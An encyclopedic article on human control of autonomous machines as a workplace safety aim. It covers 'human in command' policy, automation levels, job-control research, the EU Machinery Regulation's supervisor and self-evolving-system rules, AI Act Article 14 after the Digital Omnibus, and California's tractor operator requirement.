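# Human control of machines as a goal of workplace safety regulation

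## What human control of a machine at work means

Human control of a machine at work is a person's ability to direct, limit or stop the machine. For most of industrial history, nobody had to ask for it because machines such as cranes and tractors needed an operator to do useful work. Vehicles, robots and software that run by themselves have made human control optional, and regulators, employers and unions disagree about whether the law should require it. The dispute is mainly about occupational safety and health, the field of law and research that covers injuries and illnesses caused by work, but it also involves liability, labour relations and the protection of jobs.

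Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether people get hurt more or less often when nobody is driving. Much of it comes from the word "control", which people use to mean at least six different things.

### One vehicle, six kinds of control

Suppose an unmanned vehicle carries loads across a yard from a warehouse door to a row of trailers. Two workers load it at one end, two unload it at the other, and people on foot cross its path all day.

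An operator steers the vehicle and sets its speed, from a seat on board, from beside it with a handset, or from a desk in another building over a video link. A supervisor watches a vehicle that finds its own way, perhaps along with several others on one screen, and steps in when it gets stuck. Statutes differ on what a supervisor must be able to do. Stop authority is a weaker form of control than either of these, because it is the power to halt the vehicle but not to steer it. Anyone who can reach a stop button has it, even if they don't know where the vehicle is going.

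People can also control a machine before it starts work. An engineer can cap the vehicle's speed at walking pace, mark a boundary on its map that it may not cross, and make it brake whenever its scanner detects a person. These limits work without anyone acting, and operators often cannot override them, because they are meant to hold even when an operator is in a hurry. Control can begin earlier still, with the decision to buy the vehicle. If workers' representatives have a say in whether and when the employer introduces it and which jobs it does, they share in what European policy papers call being "in command".

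The remaining kind of control is a worker's influence over their own task, method and pace, which occupational psychologists call job control. It is separate from steering the vehicle. Loaders at the warehouse door have more of it when they can choose the order of their work, rest between loads and lift in whatever way suits their backs, and less when the vehicle arrives every ninety seconds with on-screen instructions for where each pallet goes.

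A rule can secure one kind of control and weaken another. A law may put an operator back on board to steer, but that person has very little say over their working day if dispatch software picks the route, sets the departure time and logs every pause. A union that negotiates the vehicle's introduction takes part in command in the fullest sense, but it may accept in the same agreement a loading pace that no individual can change. The engineer's speed cap protects people on foot by taking a choice away from the operator. Every machine also needs a safe state, the condition it must reach when something goes wrong. Standing still is not the safe state for a loaded vehicle halfway over a railway crossing, so even a stop button can do harm there.

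European policy writers tend to use a shorter list. *Human Control over Automation* (Koulu, 2020), a legal study of EU policy on AI, cites three labels from it. Roughly, "human in the loop" means that a person takes part in each decision, "human on the loop" that a person watches over the system, and "human in command" that a person decides on its use as a whole. None of these labels covers the loader's pace.

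### Levels of automation

Engineers have classified human control differently, by how much of a task the machine does. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, working at MIT on remotely operated undersea vehicles, drew up a scale of ten levels. At the lowest level, a person does everything. At successively higher levels, the computer offers options, recommends one, carries it out if the person approves, or carries it out unless the person objects in time. Near the top, it acts first and reports afterwards, and at the highest level it acts without involving the person.

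Later researchers found a single ladder of automation levels too simple. Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues (2022), in *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI*, describe two of the models that followed. In Kaber and Endsley's model, the person and the machine share monitoring, planning and choosing in different combinations. Kaber and Endsley found that performance was best at low to intermediate levels of automation. At higher levels people coped worse when the automation failed, and purely manual control also had drawbacks for performance and workload. Parasuraman and colleagues split the task into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting). A designer can automate each function to a different degree. For example, when a person drives a vehicle along a route that software chose, deciding is highly automated but acting is not.

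Parasuraman's group accepted even full automation of decisions, but only if nobody has to take over when the system fails or the people who must take over have time to respond. A system that relies on a supervisor to prevent a collision within half a second fails this condition, because the supervisor has to take over and has too little time to do so. People are also poor at watching a machine that rarely goes wrong.

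A level of automation describes how work is divided between people and a machine. It doesn't measure safety, and a more automated machine isn't necessarily less controlled in every sense. The yard vehicle could be at the top of Sheridan and Verplank's scale and still have a speed cap, an emergency stop button and a signed union agreement covering its use.

### Where "human in command" comes from

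"Human-in-command", the phrase with the most political weight in Europe, came from outside engineering. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) is an advisory body of the European Union in which employers, workers and other civil-society groups hold seats. On 31 May 2017 it adopted an opinion on artificial intelligence by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions. The opinion recommended a human-in-command approach, under which machines remain machines and people can keep control over them at all times. The Official Journal's Polish edition of the opinion, *Sztuczna inteligencja* (EESC, 2017), describes this as an approach based on human *control*, so "command" and "control" were used for the same idea from the start.

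Later in the same opinion, the committee used the phrase to mean job control, or something close to it. It said workers should help develop the AI systems that are to complement them, so that each worker keeps enough autonomy and control and still enjoys the job. The rapporteur, Catelijne Muller of the committee's workers' group, added another meaning in the EESC press release *Artificial Intelligence*, saying that people should also be in command of "if, when and how AI is used". She connected the idea with liability too. In Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*, she asked for a human who can explain a machine's decision, and expected that there would "always be a natural person to pursue".

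Two years later the phrase appeared in *Work for a brighter future*, a report by the Global Commission on the Future of Work, an independent panel that the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, had set up for its centenary. The eighth of the report's ten recommendations is to manage technology in support of decent work and to adopt a "human-in-command" approach to it. The executive summary explains that this means workers and managers negotiating the design of work. Social Europe's *The future of work*, an article from inside the commission, emphasizes that human beings should take the final decisions affecting work. The commission's co-chair Cyril Ramaphosa, the president of South Africa, wanted technology that frees workers "rather than reducing their control", VOA reported. None of these statements specifies whether a person should steer a vehicle,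 or who that person should be.

The wording changed from "command" to "control" in June 2020, when the main European employers' federations (BusinessEurope, SMEunited and CEEP) and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) signed a framework agreement on digitalisation. The heading of its section on AI refers to guaranteeing the "human in *control*" principle (European Social Partners, 2020). EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety and health at work, summarises the commitment as AI systems that follow this principle and are safe, fair and transparent. The agreement also contains a partnership process between employers and workers' representatives, which is closer to the older idea of command than the heading suggests.

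Employers and unions have since both used the phrase "human in command" to support their positions. The EESC adopted a later opinion in favour of stronger consultation rules where employers introduce high-risk AI. The committee's Employers' Group tabled a counter-opinion, which was defeated by 136 votes to 112, with 11 abstentions. According to *EESC Employers' Group lodges counter-opinion*, published by the Bulgarian employers' association BIA, the group argued that the EU already has a comprehensive legal framework and that fully enforcing it would ensure "human in command". The ETUC wants new legislation, and according to industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, it considers workers' right to challenge and overturn automated decisions part of the principle.

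The two sides disagree about which humans should be in command, since an employer who freely decides to buy a machine is also a human in command. De Stefano (2018), in *Negotiating the algorithm*, an ILO working paper, begins by noting that an employment contract already gives the employer authority over the worker, and that a vital function of labour law is to limit this authority. Monitoring and scheduling software increases that authority. He therefore wants unions to bargain over such systems, and wants a human to review any automated decision to speed up the work before it takes effect. He points to existing duties that could partly serve this purpose. An ILO recommendation of 1982 suggests consulting workers' representatives as soon as an employer contemplates a major change in technology that is likely to cost jobs, and an EU directive requires information and consultation on substantial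 changes in work organisation. Consultation gives workers a right to be heard, but not to veto the change.

### Four reasons, and the evidence each one needs

People who want the law to require human control give four reasons. The reasons often appear together in support of the same clause, but they need different proof.

The most familiar reason for keeping a human in control is that fewer people will get hurt. An operator may notice a colleague behind the trailer whom the scanner missed. Testing this would require comparing injuries per hour that people spend near the vehicle, with and without an operator, and counting everybody in the yard, not only the driver. It would also help to know how often a person's intervention prevented a collision and how often it caused one. Vecellio Segate and Daly (2023), in *Encoding the Enforcement of Safety Standards into Smart Robots*, propose that robots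 which work alongside people should enforce the safety rules themselves, and think that this "may paradoxically prove safer" than leaving enforcement to humans. They also point out that a robot without the right parameters may register a human correction as noise. Theirs is a legal proposal, and only accident data could show whether such robots would be safer.

Another reason for human control is that someone should be answerable. Koulu notes that writers on the subject defend human control partly because liability law needs a responsible person. De Stefano wants people and their organisations to remain accountable for every decision that directly affects workers, so that no one can use the machine's decision as an excuse. But a person at the controls can be blamed for harm that was someone else's fault. The ETUC warns in *Artificial Intelligence for Workers Not Just for Profit* that without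 clear rules, liability may fall on the workers who operate AI systems and not on the companies that develop them. Useful evidence would show who paid and who went to court after real accidents, and whether those people had the time, information and authority to prevent the harm. A legislature can also make the owner or manufacturer answerable by name, even with nobody on board, so this reason supports requiring an operator only where that simpler approach fails.

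A third reason for human control is to protect workers' dignity and health. The relevant evidence is stress, exhaustion, sickness absence and workers' own accounts of their jobs; accident counts have little bearing on it. Part of the claim cannot be tested with evidence. Koulu observes that many scholars treat the human element as indispensable in itself without saying much about why, and no survey could refute the view that a person should never take orders from a machine. The testable part favours giving workers control over their own work and a say over new technology. It favours keeping a human operator only if the operator's job is a decent one.

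A rule requiring human control can also aim to preserve jobs. Judging it by that aim requires knowing how many jobs it saved, at what pay and at what cost, and what happened to drivers in places without such a rule. Injury figures are not evidence either way. Preserving jobs is an ordinary aim for a union, and the law has other ways to pursue it. De Stefano cites an ILO database in which more than 60 countries impose duties of information and consultation on employers planning collective redundancies. He concedes that these procedures soften job losses but cannot prevent them on their own, which partly explains why a union might prefer a clause that keeps a person at the machine.

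Koulu criticizes EU policy documents for relying on human oversight without taking account of earlier research on its shortcomings. She is writing about automated legal decisions, not vehicles, but the objection applies to any rule that relies on a person's attention for safety.

### The hierarchy of controls

Safety professionals also use "control" in an older sense, for any measure against a hazard, and they rank these measures in a "hierarchy of controls". Removing the hazard comes first, followed by replacing it with something less dangerous, and then by engineering controls such as guards and automatic brakes. Administrative controls (training, warning signs, procedures) rank lower, and protective equipment such as helmets comes last. The ranking rests on the idea that a measure will eventually fail if it depends on people behaving correctly every time. The EU's 1989 framework directive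 on safety and health at work lists employers' duties in a similar order, starting with avoiding risks and ending with instructing workers.

Under the ranking, a driverless vehicle is the better choice in the yard. A driver on board can go over with the vehicle when it tips, and is exposed to its vibration for eight hours a day. Removing the driver ends that exposure, and a law that requires an operator on board brings it back. The public bodies that advocate human control do not dispute this. In its 2017 opinion, the EESC saw significant benefits in giving AI work that is dangerous, heavy, exhausting, dirty or repetitive. EU-OSHA's policy brief *Advanced robotics and automation* describes robots that remove people completely from hazardous surroundings as a clear opportunity, and also calls "human in control" a leading design guideline.

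The two statements are compatible, because the guideline concerns job control, meaning how much say workers have over their tasks and whether they can understand what the robot is doing. Workers can have both from a control room. A rule conflicts with the hierarchy when it fixes where the person must be. A rule that someone must operate the vehicle allows remote operation, although a remote operator has a narrower view and cannot feel the load. But if the operator must sit on the vehicle, the rule itself requires the exposure.

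Removing the driver from a vehicle removes a hazard to the driver, but the loaders are still exposed to the vehicle and no longer have a driver watching out for them. They depend instead on a scanner and a brake. The hierarchy of controls ranks engineering controls above human vigilance, but that ranking is a presumption rather than a measurement, and it holds here only if the scanner can detect a crouching worker in rain or dust. People also still have to free stuck vehicles, clean their sensors and repair them, all of which bring them close to a machine that may start to move.

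A supervisor's alertness is an administrative control, which ranks near the bottom of the hierarchy of controls. A law that accepts a supervisor as a substitute for automatic braking therefore lets a yard rely on a weaker type of control. A supervisor may be worth having in addition to the brake, but determining whether the added safety justifies the wage requires data.

### What control does for workers' health

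Niehaus and her colleagues at Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health define "human in control" from the worker's side, as autonomy over decisions, timing and methods. A worker can have some of these without the others. For example, a loader may choose how to lift but have no influence on when the next load arrives.

The theories reviewed here agree that low job control is bad for people but differ on the details. Ulich distinguishes between flexibility in carrying out and scheduling the work, freedom to shape one's own procedures, and authority to decide what the task is. In Karasek's model, high demands with little decision latitude produce strain and endanger health, while high demands with a lot of latitude make for an active and healthy job. Demerouti and colleagues add that other resources, such as support from colleagues, can make up for missing control. Warr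 argues that too much control is also harmful, like an overdose of a vitamin, but he does not specify the right amount.

Automation can increase or reduce workers' control over their jobs. Niehaus and colleagues cite interviews by Fréour and colleagues in one organisation, where digital tools took over repetitive tasks without reducing workers' autonomy and gave them time for more valuable work. Problems tend to arise when a machine takes over the interesting tasks and leaves a person to stand by.

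Data on ordinary workplaces come from DiWaBe, a 2019 German telephone survey that reached more than 8,000 employees in about 2,000 firms. The analysis covered 6,153 of these employees. Interviewers asked how often technology gave them instructions, for instance about the next step of the work, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always). The averages were 2.28 for information and communication technology and 2.24 for machines and tools, between "rarely" and "sometimes".

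People who took more instructions from either information technology or machines reported less freedom to organise their work, set their speed, choose their approach and influence how much they had to do. They also reported more repetition, which was the strongest link in the data (standardised coefficients of 0.18 for information technology and 0.19 for machines). More instructions from machines were also associated with more physical exhaustion (0.10) and feeling more drained (0.07), but not with emotional exhaustion. More instructions from information technology were not associated with any of these three health measures.

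That result fits the theories poorly. Information technology had the stronger link with lost freedom to organise the work and choose an approach, so on a simple reading it should have been linked to exhaustion too. Niehaus and colleagues suggest that people who work mainly with such technology start with more control and can lose some without harm. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The associations are also small. A coefficient of 0.10 means that a worker one standard deviation higher on machine instructions is, on average, a tenth of a standard deviation higher on exhaustion. Only about 16 per cent of the people approached took part, all the answers are self-reports, and workers were not randomly assigned to their jobs. Firms may install instruction-giving machines where the work was already exhausting. The researchers say that they cannot separate the effect of a machine making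 decisions from the effect of how an employer designed and introduced it.

The survey does provide fairly good evidence of a pattern of automation that is contrary to the engineering models. Under those models, machines should gather information and do routine physical work, while people make the decisions that need expertise. Niehaus and colleagues found that a substantial part of automation in German firms applies to decisions, while workers still do the physical work. In the yard, for example, a screen shows the loaders which pallet to lift next, and a law about who steers the vehicle would not cover this.

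## The European Union's rules for machines that run themselves

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and adds rules for mobile machines that work without a driver. From 20 January 2027, anyone selling vehicles in Europe like the one in the yard will have to follow it.

The EU's Machinery Regulation is a law about products, and it requires manufacturers to design each machine to meet the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III. It contains almost nothing about how many people employers should put on a shift or how to train them. Article 5 leaves the protection of workers during use to the Member States, whose rules may not permit changes to a machine that conflict with the regulation. The regulation therefore covers human control only as a property of the machine,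 requiring designers to make some human actions possible and others impossible.

The regulation covers driverless forklifts but mostly excludes driverless farm tractors. It exempts agricultural tractors, cars and lorries that have their own EU approval rules, along with seagoing ships and mine winding gear. It still applies to machinery mounted on an exempt tractor or lorry.

### From driver to supervisor

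In the recitals, the European Union's legislators justify the new rules by noting that machines less dependent on human operators had come onto the market. These machines did defined tasks in structured surroundings but could learn new actions, and the legislators expected later ones to cope with less orderly places such as construction sites. A European Commission report of February 2020 had found gaps in how product safety law, including the 2006 directive, covered AI and robotics.

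Most of the chapter on mobile machinery still assumes a driver, meaning the person responsible for the machine's movement, who may ride on it, walk with it or guide it by remote control. A machine with a ride-on driver must be unable to travel unless the driver is at the controls. A machine with a driver on foot may move only while the driver keeps acting on the control, and only at a speed that suits someone walking. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if the driver loses control, or if the machine receives a stop signal, detects a fault in a safety-related part, or receives no validation signal within a set time.

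Under all these rules the machine stops when the driver is gone, but autonomous mobile machinery can run without a driver. Section 3.1.1 of Annex III defines it as mobile machinery with an autonomous mode, in which the machine ensures all its essential safety functions in its travel and working area "without permanent interaction of an operator". The supervisor is the person responsible for supervising the machine. The supervisory function is a device for remote, non-permanent surveillance that lets the supervisor receive information or alerts and give "limited orders".

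| Person in charge | Can steer? | What happens without that person |
|---|---|---|
| Driver on board | Yes | The machine cannot travel |
| Driver on foot | Yes | The machine stops when the driver releases the control |
| Driver at a remote control | Yes | The machine stops automatically when it loses the driver's control or signal |
| Supervisor | No | The machine carries on between interventions, but cannot operate if the supervisory function is inactive |

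The definition depends on whether a person or the machine performs the safety functions, regardless of which chooses the route. A vehicle that finds its own way across the yard but needs someone at a screen to brake for pedestrians is not autonomous in this sense. Its manufacturer would presumably have to treat the person at the screen as a driver and fit the automatic stops required for remote control.

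### What a supervisor can do

Section 3.2.4 of Annex III describes the supervisory function. It begins with the words "where relevant", and the regulation contains no test of relevance, so a manufacturer may apparently conclude from the risk assessment that a particular autonomous machine doesn't need the function.

Where the function exists, it must let the supervisor receive information from the machine remotely. It must also limit the supervisor's commands to stopping the machine, starting it, or moving it to a safe position and a safe state so that it causes no other risks. The supervisor may not steer the machine through traffic or raise its speed, and so has much less control than a remote driver.

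The equipment may accept these orders only if the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and only if the protective devices are operational. "Indirectly" presumably allows cameras, and since the section sets no maximum distance, the supervisor's desk could be in another town. The condition makes sense for starting and moving a truck, which nobody should do blind, but it is odd for stopping one. The sentence covers all the supervisor's actions, including stopping, so read literally, it requires the remote stop to be disabled when the video fails, which is when a supervisor might want it most.

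The legislators can hardly have meant the truck to keep driving then. Section 1.2.6 forbids a lost connection to create a hazard, and section 3.2.4 rules out operation while the supervisory function is inactive. A designer could satisfy all these clauses by making the truck stop itself when the picture disappears. But the drafting is untidy, and it would help if the harmonised standards settled the point. These are technical documents that manufacturers can follow to be presumed compliant.

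The information the supervisor receives must give a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and safe positioning. It must also alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that require the supervisor to intervene.

The regulation comes closest to requiring human control of an autonomous machine when it bars the machine from operating with its supervisory function inactive. This requirement is limited because it concerns the device and its connection. Section 3.2.4 doesn't require the manufacturer to check that anyone is at the desk. It also doesn't limit the number of machines per supervisor, or set a response time or a qualification. A truck could keep running after its supervisor had logged in and left the desk. Whether the employer had then broken national safety law is a separate question.

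### What the machine must do by itself

Under section 3.3, the control system of an autonomous machine must perform the safety functions by itself, even when someone gives orders through the supervisory function. If a supervisor orders an autonomous truck to a parking bay and a worker is standing in the way, the truck must still brake. European policy papers put people in command of machines, but for decisions that take a second or less, the EU's machine law puts the machine's protection of the people around it above a supervisor's orders.

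Section 3.3.3 requires the manufacturer to protect people from the vehicle as it travels in one or both of two ways, depending on the risk assessment. The machine can work in an enclosed zone, with guards or protective devices around the edge, or it can carry devices intended to detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. An enclosed zone ranks higher in the hierarchy of controls because it ends most people's exposure while the machine is running. Detection lets people and machines share a floor, which is why warehouse operators want it, but the protection depends on how well the detector works. The regulation requires devices "intended to" detect people but sets no detection rate, stopping distance or test for difficult conditions, such as a worker crouching in dust. Standards and assessors have to decide how well the devices must perform.

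The same chapter requires designers to account for the risks of the place where the machine will move. A steering failure must not affect safety, since nobody on board can be expected to take over the steering.

Machines that learn after they leave the factory get further limits. The regulation describes them as having "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic", and section 1.2.1 sets three conditions for their control systems:

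- The control system must not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space. A truck that discovers a quicker route through the canteen may not take it.
- It must allow the recording of data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems. Whoever holds the data must keep it for one year after collection.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine in order to maintain its inherent safety.

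Under the first condition, an engineer controls the machine in advance by setting its boundary. The third condition more likely means that an engineer must be able to repair what the machine has learned than that a worker on the floor may overrule it. Its stated purpose is to keep the machine inherently safe, and section 1.2.1 doesn't specify who would have a right to intervene.

The recording requirement matters for the argument that someone should be answerable for an accident, because it gives investigators data to work with. But the records are kept exclusively to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The clause gives injured workers and safety representatives no right to see them, and a manufacturer might even cite the word "exclusively" as a ground for refusing. The same restriction applies to a second log, of interventions and of the versions of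 safety software uploaded after sale, which must cover five years.

A related rule in section 1.2.1 covers every control system. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules if the change could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. A shift manager who wants the truck to brake later to save time should find that setting unavailable, because the rule protects people on foot by denying that control to the people who run the truck.

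### Supervision and the rule against long watching

Section 1.1.6 of Annex III seems to conflict with this supervision. It requires designers to reduce the operator's fatigue and physical and psychological stress to the minimum possible, taking into account a list of ergonomic principles. One is to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", although a supervisor's job is to monitor. Another is to avoid a work rate determined by the machine, which matters most in warehouses.

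The two sections are legally compatible. The supervisory function is by definition non-permanent surveillance, and the machine must alert the supervisor when it needs help. A supervisor can therefore do paperwork until an alarm sounds and still satisfy section 3.2.4, without having to concentrate for long periods. Section 1.6.4 also requires designers to limit the need for operator intervention in general, so the regulation favours a supervisor with little to do.

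Alerts about people in the way will usually come from the same sensors that guide the vehicle, so a person the sensors miss will not trigger an alert. A truck stuck behind a pallet will detect the obstruction and message the supervisor, but it will send no message about a worker kneeling behind the pallet if its scanner misses them. Only a supervisor who happened to be watching could notice the worker. People are bad at watching continuously, and designers are supposed to avoid requiring it under section 1.1.6.

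A manufacturer could add an independent sensor, such as a ceiling camera, that alerts the supervisor when the truck's own scanner fails. The same camera could also trigger the brake directly, much faster than a person who has to look up, understand the picture and press a button. It is hard to think of a case in which routing the warning through a supervisor makes a collision less likely.

The regulation requires the machine to avoid collisions without relying on the supervisor as a backup for its detector. The supervisor is left with slower problems, such as a shifted load, smoke in an aisle or a truck that has stopped for no visible reason. This meets the condition that Parasuraman's group set for full automation, that nobody should have to take over at a moment's notice. The supervisor is probably most useful for judging whether it is safe to start again, but Section 1.2.3 lets a machine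 in automatic mode restart after a stoppage without anyone's intervention, provided that this creates no hazard.

The tension can return when one person supervises many machines. If each truck needs help once an hour, a supervisor with two trucks has an easy shift, but a supervisor with twenty has to respond every three minutes on average and must again concentrate all day, at a rate set by the machines. The manufacturer designed the screen for one truck or for a fleet, but the employer, whom section 1.1.6 doesn't bind, decides how many trucks to buy and how many people to employ.

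### One autonomous forklift

An electric forklift that carries pallets between high racks and a loading bay shows how the requirements apply together. Nobody needs to enter the racks during a shift, so the manufacturer can rely there on a fence and on gates that stop the truck when they open. Order pickers walk through the bay all day, and a fence there would block the work, so the truck also needs scanners.

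If the truck learns, section 1.1.6 also requires the manufacturer, where relevant, to design it to respond to people adequately and appropriately, for instance through words or movements, and to tell operators in a comprehensible way what it is about to do. A light projected on the floor ahead of the truck might be enough. The duty to communicate doesn't extend to the order pickers, because they don't operate the truck. They are "exposed persons", the regulation's term for people in a danger zone. A sensible manufacturer would still make the signal visible to them, because the risk assessment has to cover everyone who might get hurt.

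When a picker steps out from behind a stack, the truck must detect the picker and brake. The supervisor has no part in this.

When a broken pallet blocks the aisle, the truck stops and alerts the supervisor, who looks through the camera and can order the truck back to a parking place. The supervisor can't steer it around the debris remotely, so someone has to go in and clear the aisle, or climb on and drive the truck out. If someone drives it, the mode selected must override the autonomous mode, and the truck may travel only while the driver is at the controls. To save people the walk, a manufacturer can add a remote driving mode with its automatic stops. The same employee would then switch between supervising and driving from the desk, with different powers in each role.

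Suppose the wireless link fails while the truck is holding a pallet six metres up. The truck can't continue working, because the supervisory function is inactive. It also can't just cut all power, because under section 1.2.6 neither the machine's parts nor anything it holds may fall. The safe state might be to brake and hold the load, or to brake and lower it slowly, depending on what is underneath. The manufacturer has to work this out in advance.

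The forklift also needs an emergency stop, which under section 1.2.4.3 must back up other safeguards, not replace them. However, section 3.3.3 exempts the travelling function from the general requirements on stopping, including this one. On a strict reading, the emergency-stop rule covers the forks and the mast, while the wheels come under the separate requirements for braking. The duty to make sure the emergency stop also stops the wheels comes from the risk assessment, not from the section on emergency stops.

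Software updates can change the truck after it is sold. The risk assessment should already cover any update the manufacturer foresaw. But suppose the warehouse retrains the person detector on its own video, which the manufacturer had not planned for. If the added risk calls for new protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, the retraining counts as a "substantial modification" under the law. Whoever made the modification must then carry out a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a machine meets the requirements.

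### Article 14 of the AI Act and the Digital Omnibus

The Machinery Regulation was meant to work alongside the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets rules for AI systems in all sectors. The strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems and, according to the European Commission, cover data governance, transparency, documentation, human oversight and robustness. An AI system in a machine counts as high-risk if it is a safety component and the machine needs a third-party conformity assessment.

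Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight should be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when something is wrong and remain aware of their tendency to trust its output too much. They must also be able to disregard or override that output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar control that halts it in a safe state.

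Much of this fits the forklift, because the supervisor's screen and stop command already provide some of what Article 14 requires. The power to override is harder to apply. A person who reviews an AI system's recommendation on a loan can disagree and record a different decision, but a supervisor who thinks the scanner has mistaken a shadow for a worker can't order the truck to drive on, because the machine must perform its safety functions whatever the supervisor orders. The two requirements don't flatly contradict each other, since Article 14 requires its measures only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate. But someone applying it to forklifts would have to decide whether a right to override can ever include the brake, and machine safety is a good reason to decide that it can't.

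Article 14 of the AI Act will not apply directly to machinery. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's annex of product laws when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products in Section B, and the substantive requirements have to come through the law for their sector.

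In place of the direct rules, the Commission must add new requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under a power granted by the Parliament and the Council. These must reflect the relevant requirements of the AI Act, including the section that contains Article 14, and four further articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They must ensure a level of protection "consistent with" the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. The Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting within two months, or four if they extend the period.

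Until standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act. A high-risk system that complies with them is presumed to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for such systems.

The AI Act's high-risk rules had not yet begun to apply to machinery when the Omnibus took it out of their scope. They were due in August 2027, and the Omnibus postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028, for all products in this group, including those that stayed in Section A. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a note for businesses from November 2026, points out that this date is fixed whether or not standards are ready. If the Commission meets its deadline, workers near AI-equipped machines will get the new protections on the same day as users of AI-equipped lifts. The change of section does, however, make the content of those protections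 less certain and remove a safeguard against delay, because the Omnibus's amendments to the Machinery Regulation include no fallback if the delegated act is late.

### Duplication or dilution

The machinery industry's main complaint was that it would have to prove the same thing twice. A forklift's anti-collision system would have needed one assessment under the AI Act as a component and another under the Machinery Regulation as part of the truck. EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that after the Omnibus a single manufacturer should in principle need only one. The cost of a second assessment would fall mostly on small and medium-sized firms, since they make up about 98 per cent of companies in the sector, according to the legislators.

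Industry also complained that the rules were unclear. The *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation*, published in January 2026 by the European machine-tool association CECIMO, warned that companies and authorities might interpret the requirements on data corruption and software logs differently, because the requirements must also align with the EU's new cybersecurity law. According to the ETUC, industry asked to delay those two requirements until 11 December 2027 and to postpone third-party assessment of machines that use AI for safety. The ETUC strongly opposed the request, arguing that machines with AI safety functions are on the high-risk list for a reason and that a delay would increase uncertainty and probably lead to machines that don't comply. In CEN-CENELEC's *‘Don’t Stop Me Now’*, the unions add that the bodies responsible for third-party assessment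 can obtain accreditation before harmonised standards exist.

One of the unclear phrases matters a great deal for forklifts. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, reports that the category of machines with embedded AI safety systems covers those with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and that industry representatives say the meaning of this has not been finally clarified. Many person detectors learn from images before sale and do not change afterwards. If "self-evolving" includes them, trucks that use them fall into this category and need a third-party assessment. If it means only systems that go on learning in use, these trucks might not need that assessment, unless another category covers them. They might then also be exempt from the high-risk requirements, which depend on third-party assessment. The interpretation of "self-evolving"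 could affect more trucks than the move from Section A to Section B.

In August 2026, after the Omnibus had entered into force, authors from the ETUC set out the unions' objection in Social Europe. They blamed the change on sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry and called it unnecessary, because the AI Act already contained ways to avoid duplication. The text of the Omnibus supports this last point. Its recital 37 describes the AI Act as complementing product laws "without duplicating them", and names three provisions that let companies fold an AI assessment into their existing procedures. Yet recital 42 justifies the removal of machinery by saying that the two laws "might lead to overlaps". The legislators may have thought the existing provisions too weak to prevent overlaps in practice, but they don't explain why machinery needed a different solution from lifts or toys.

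The ETUC paper is less convincing when it states that the Machinery Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations. The regulation does limit self-evolving systems, require that their safety decisions can be recorded, and require that safety software be protected against tampering. It lacks rules on the data used to train a system and on the company's quality management. Training data matter for a person detector because a system trained on few images of people crouching is likely to miss them.

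Their article opens with an invented example in which a forklift's AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes, and the driver brakes in time. The article uses the example to argue for tested systems, traceable failures and effective human oversight. The example supports oversight only because there is a driver on the truck. The supervisor of an autonomous forklift has no brake pedal and probably isn't looking, so only a better detector would help the colleague.

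The paper also warns that a narrower definition of "safety component" would push systems like this one out of the high-risk category. The Omnibus revised the definition to cover AI systems whose intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. It excludes systems that serve only user assistance, efficiency, automation or convenience. Emergency braking for pedestrians seems clearly covered. Features such as a display that highlights people near the truck are borderline, because a provider could describe them as either warning systems or driver assistance. Software that plans the truck's routes is excluded if efficiency is its only purpose, even if it decides how often a truck crosses a busy floor.

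The outcome now depends on the delegated act. The ETUC authors reported that the Commission had launched a proposal to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, but did not describe its wording. They said nobody yet knew precisely how each safeguard would carry over. They want a timetable with milestones, a role for unions and safety experts, and the new rules in place well before the deadline. EUROGIP, which is not a party to the dispute, also thinks the effect depends on what the delegated acts contain.

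From January 2027 to August 2028, manufacturers will sell autonomous forklifts under the Machinery Regulation alone. A machine must meet the regulation's requirements when it enters the market or service, so forklifts from this period may stay in use for years without meeting the later AI requirements, unless someone substantially modifies them or the delegated act provides otherwise.

The list of AI Act provisions that the Commission must carry over also omits Article 26, which requires an employer who uses a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The omission is logical in a law for manufacturers, but it means that only national law and the general duties in the 1989 framework directive govern who supervises the trucks and how many each person watches.

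## California's rule that a tractor must have an operator at the controls

The EU's Machinery Regulation lets the person in charge of an autonomous machine work remotely, but California's workplace safety code requires that person to be on the machine. Section 3441(b) of Title 8 of the code says all self-propelled farm equipment moving under its own power must "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". Manufacturers and growers have tried to change the rule since 2018. The state has mostly answered that it first needs data on driverless machines working near people.

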